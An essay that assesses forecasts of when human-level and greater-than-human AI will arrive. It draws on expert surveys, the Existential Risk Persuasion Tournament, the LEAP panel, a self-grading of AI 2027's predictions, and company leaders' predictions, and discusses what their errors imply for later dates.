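Another reason the list contains only failures is that nobody has yet built greater-than-human AI. Until somebody does, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, and nobody can grade the rest, some of which may be accurate. The early failures are good evidence against Simon's certainty, since he was wrong by at least 41 years, but they are weaker evidence against people who now give later dates.

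In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for patterns in 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years from the time of writing. They reported that experts' predictions resembled both those of non-experts and earlier predictions that had failed. If so, the experts probably knew nothing useful about the date.

The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, noticed that the data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column marking predictions that relied on expert authority, so an expert who argued from a model of computer progress would have counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

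The comparison with failed predictions has a different weakness. A prediction made in 1980 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date less than 32 years ahead, so the failed group was bound to contain mostly short forecasts. The remaining finding is that experts' predictions differed by decades, so most of them must be wrong.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Collections like this one include only people who chose to publish a prediction, while a survey can ask everyone in a group. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of experts conducted in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a machine would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

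AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. For the 2023 survey, according to its *FAQ*, the team wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone it could reach who had recently published at one of six leading venues. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the team paid people to take part. About 15% responded, a fairly normal rate for such a large mailing. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond and tended to expect HLMI sooner, so the published dates are probably slightly later than the full group would have given.

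Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table shows the year in which the average curve reaches 50% for HLMI.

| Survey | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

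The last survey dates from December 2024, but its results were nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them in 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The newest comparable figures come from the expert panel of spring 2026, whose answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though under a different definition.

Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which ChatGPT appeared. Before that, researchers had not been steadily moving all their forecasts earlier. Grace and colleagues compared answers on 18 narrower tasks from the 2016 survey, such as folding laundry. By 2022 and 2023, researchers had moved their forecasts later for 15 of the tasks and earlier for only three.

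The dates for full automation of labour, which covers every occupation instead of every task, went from 2136 to 2164 and then to 2116. The surveyors don't know why these dates are so much later than the ones for HLMI. One possible reason is the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first may well lead people to give a later date. Another possible reason is that only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

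A second framing effect is easier to isolate. The team split the respondents at random, so the two halves should have held much the same opinions. It gave one half a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the median answers from 2023.

| Question | Every task (HLMI) | Every occupation |
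|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | (not asked) |
| Chance within 50 years | (not asked) | 10% |

Survey respondents who were asked for the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would have a 50% chance of existing put it 20 years away, while those asked for the probability of HLMI by a given year reached 50% only at 40 years. A forecaster with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both questions, so many respondents probably had no definite view before taking the survey.

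Averages also hide how much the answers vary. In one group, the mean time until an even chance of full automation was 784,000 years, because a few people gave enormous numbers. When Adamczewski combined tasks with occupations and used medians throughout, the chance of full automation was 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. For 2048, a quarter of respondents gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%. A newspaper that reports "experts expect human-level AI by 2047" is using the answers to only one of two questions and leaving out almost all of the disagreement.

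The changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts asks nearly identical questions each time and any framing effect should be about the same. In 2023, even the half of respondents that tended to give later dates expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than the whole sample had in 2022. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power have also shifted toward earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence. It does so less than it would if the methods were independent, because the people behind all of them were watching the same new AI models come out.

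### The Persuasion Tournament

Nobody can grade a forecast for 2047 yet, but some forecasts with earlier deadlines can now be checked. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 superforecasters and specialists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of these questions now have answers. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did.

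The Olympiad in the table is the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in which AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The other three rows cover standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Each figure is the chance the group had given to the result that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
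| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold standard at the Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of these outcomes at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on language models improving quickly after 2022, so the evidence that the experts were the better judges of AI may be closer to a single ratio, between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, which would be strong evidence if the results were independent.

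Timing explains some of the surprise. The participants met between June and October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, and OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was. Assuming from the AI results that technology always arrives sooner than forecasters think would have made these climate forecasts even worse.

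Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the existing trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

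This result is less damning than it sounds, because many of the questions concerned unlikely disasters that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and "no change" is nearly always right about those. Still, extending past trends would have predicted 2025 as well as the forecasters did. For greater-than-human AI, though, there is no agreed trend to extend.

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the short-run questions and their beliefs about various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so nobody can yet use that accuracy, as the organisers had hoped, to decide whose long-run forecasts to believe. This is only moderate evidence that no link exists, since most of the 38 short-run questions had nothing to do with AI and the groups' scores were so similar. It also concerns only beliefs about catastrophe, and the organisers might have found a link with beliefs about when AI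 will surpass people.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that participants spent four months trying to persuade one another, with rewards for good arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. Those most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by a wrong forecast soon.

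### Tests that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which puts new questions to experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In its founding report of November 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium problems, a set of mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026, an OpenAI model settled the one about fluid flow.

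Researchers in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024 had been much further off. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. That median still allows some chance of an early success. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance over 30 years would imply about 4.5% over the first two. Todd had given 7% by the end of 2027. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict the breakthrough, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

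Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and has graded his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He was more optimistic than most of the panel in his forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
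| METR time horizon (at 80% success) | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

All the errors in the table are underestimates, but their sizes differ greatly. By September 2026 the FrontierMath score was already about three times what Todd had expected for the end of the year, whereas revenue reached its forecast level only about half a year early. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on national income or employment.

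Todd gives two reasons for his forecasting errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that has gone from 2% to 4% will next reach 8%, 16% and 32%, although it is natural to expect 6% after 4%. Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then improved.

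LEAP's members disagree with each other as much as the survey respondents did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median superforecaster expected low scores on the hardest LiveCodeBench Pro problems, but a quarter expected at least 60% by 2030. The institute plans to find out which members were most accurate on questions like this and what those members believe about other things. That would repeat the tournament's test of short-run forecasting skill with many more questions about AI.

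Some of LEAP's answers will be hard to grade. One question described several possible states of AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would later choose each as the closest match. The average expert's answer for "rapid" progress was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as if it were the chance of rapid progress and corrected the wording after critics objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

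Two panellists could both answer 23% while holding very different beliefs about AI progress. One might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The other might think there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone calls it rapid.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Some forecasters did not underestimate AI progress. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own programming and reach superintelligence in 2027. They included many figures so that people could check the scenario, and Lifland and Kokotajlo did so in February 2026 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

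They estimated that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of events in the scenario would take about 18 months in the world. In July, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75%, and by October Todd was reporting 70–90%.

The individual predictions were wrong in both directions. The scenario predicted that AI would improve from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best model scored 74.5%, less than a fifth of the expected gain, though OpenAI later found many faulty problems in the test, which may explain part of the shortfall. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario at the end of 2025, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. By September 2026 the gap had widened, with Anthropic earning about $65 billion a year against the $38 billion predicted for the leading company.

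Lifland and Kokotajlo's published graph of their forecast for METR's time horizon contained an error. Progress ran at 66% of the pace in that graph, but at 104% of the pace their model gives when drawn correctly. Treating each prediction separately, instead of grouping them by subject first, raises their overall February result from about 65% to a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The forecasters graded themselves, which is a reason for caution, though they published the full list of predictions and results. There is also reason to judge them less harshly, because *AI 2027* describes the course of events they thought most likely, which Todd notes was earlier than their median forecast. Someone who expects a building to take two years if all goes well, but knows it could take six, may sensibly call two years the most likely outcome and still give it less than even odds.

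Company leaders have also been too optimistic, though people disagree about by how much. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and counted four as misses. The misses were Musk's prediction, computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, and OpenAI head Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The only correct prediction was the one about the Olympiad gold medal.

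Todd thinks the leaders were only slightly too optimistic. He says someone who allowed six to 18 months for their six-month predictions would have done well. His view differs from the website's partly because the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss, while he treats it as a modest error in timing. The website also chooses the most attention-getting predictions, which are probably bolder than the rest. Hinton's prediction is the hardest to excuse as a small delay because its deadline was 2021.

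### Applying the errors to later dates

A crude adjustment would scale the long-range forecasts by the size of the short-range errors. In August 2025, Todd expected AI to reach 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, at least 53 months away. It reached 94% in 13 months, about four times as fast. In December 2024, the researchers gave HLMI even odds of arriving within about 17 years. Dividing those 17 years by four would bring their date forward to early 2029.

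This factor of four, however, comes from a single mathematics test. The comparable ratio for the share of work tasks done with AI's help is about 1.4, and forecasts of national income and employment needed no correction. Greater-than-human AI has to cover virtually every intellectual task, so the areas where progress is slowest probably matter more than those where it is fastest. AI has beaten expectations by the most on tests with quick, clear answers, which are also the easiest things to write forecasting questions about.

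Any correction would also have to fit the current forecasters. Todd has already changed his methods, so a listener who moved his latest dates earlier because of his mistakes in August 2025 would be correcting him twice. *AI 2027* would need the opposite correction, toward later dates.

The record suggests that sceptics who give a specific achievement on a test a low chance in the next two years, simply because it would be surprising, are probably setting the chance too low. Both groups in the tournament made that mistake about AI in 2022, and most of the LEAP panel repeated it in 2025. People who take a company leader's date literally are probably expecting progress too early. Most of what happened fell between these two sets of forecasts.

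Nobody has yet shown skill at forecasting when greater-than-human AI will arrive. Simon, Good and Musk were wrong about dates that have passed, and no predicted date can be confirmed until it arrives. Forecasters can be tested far more easily on odds between 5% and 60% than on the tiny risks that divided F and G. But the tests need events that resemble the arrival of greater-than-human AI, and a FrontierMath score resembles it only slightly.

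### The questions that resolve in 2030

The AI Futures Project's forecast of a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028 can be checked first. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One of them is whether Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. It bears more directly on greater-than-human AI than any question graded so far.

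A yes would be far more informative than a no.

| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 1% | 9% | Experts, by 9 to 1 |
| No | 99% | 91% | Superforecasters, by 1.09 to 1 |

Someone who began by trusting the groups equally would be 90% confident in the experts' figure after a yes, but only 52% confident in the superforecasters' after a no. By these figures, a no in 2030 would do little to vindicate sceptics, because even the more optimistic group thought a no was ten times as likely as a yes. One philosopher's verdict is also an unreliable test, since he might affirm that some system is AGI while most of his colleagues deny it, and AGI is a lower bar than greater-than-human AI.

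Other questions due that year concern the share of people in richer countries who are working or looking for work, American spending on computer research, and the share of American national income that comes from software and information services. These should be better tests of skill. Their answers are numbers, so grades can reflect how far off each forecaster was, whereas a yes-or-no question about an unlikely event barely separates good forecasters from bad ones. They also cover AI's effects on the economy, which benchmarks can't measure. If employment and the software industry change as suddenly as the mathematics scores did, the people who expected only gradual economic effects will have been wrong.

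The 2030 results will also let the organisers compare forecasts made about eight years ahead with those made three years ahead. If the same people do well on both, that will be some reason to think forecasting skill lasts over longer periods, and to give more weight to those people's forecasts for 2050. If the best forecasters for 2025 turn out to be ordinary for 2030, that will be a reason to distrust everyone's forecasts for the middle of the century.

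Many of the forecasters have changed their minds since 2022. Their old answers can still show who judges AI well, but anyone who wants to use that information in 2030 will have to ask the best forecasters for new answers.
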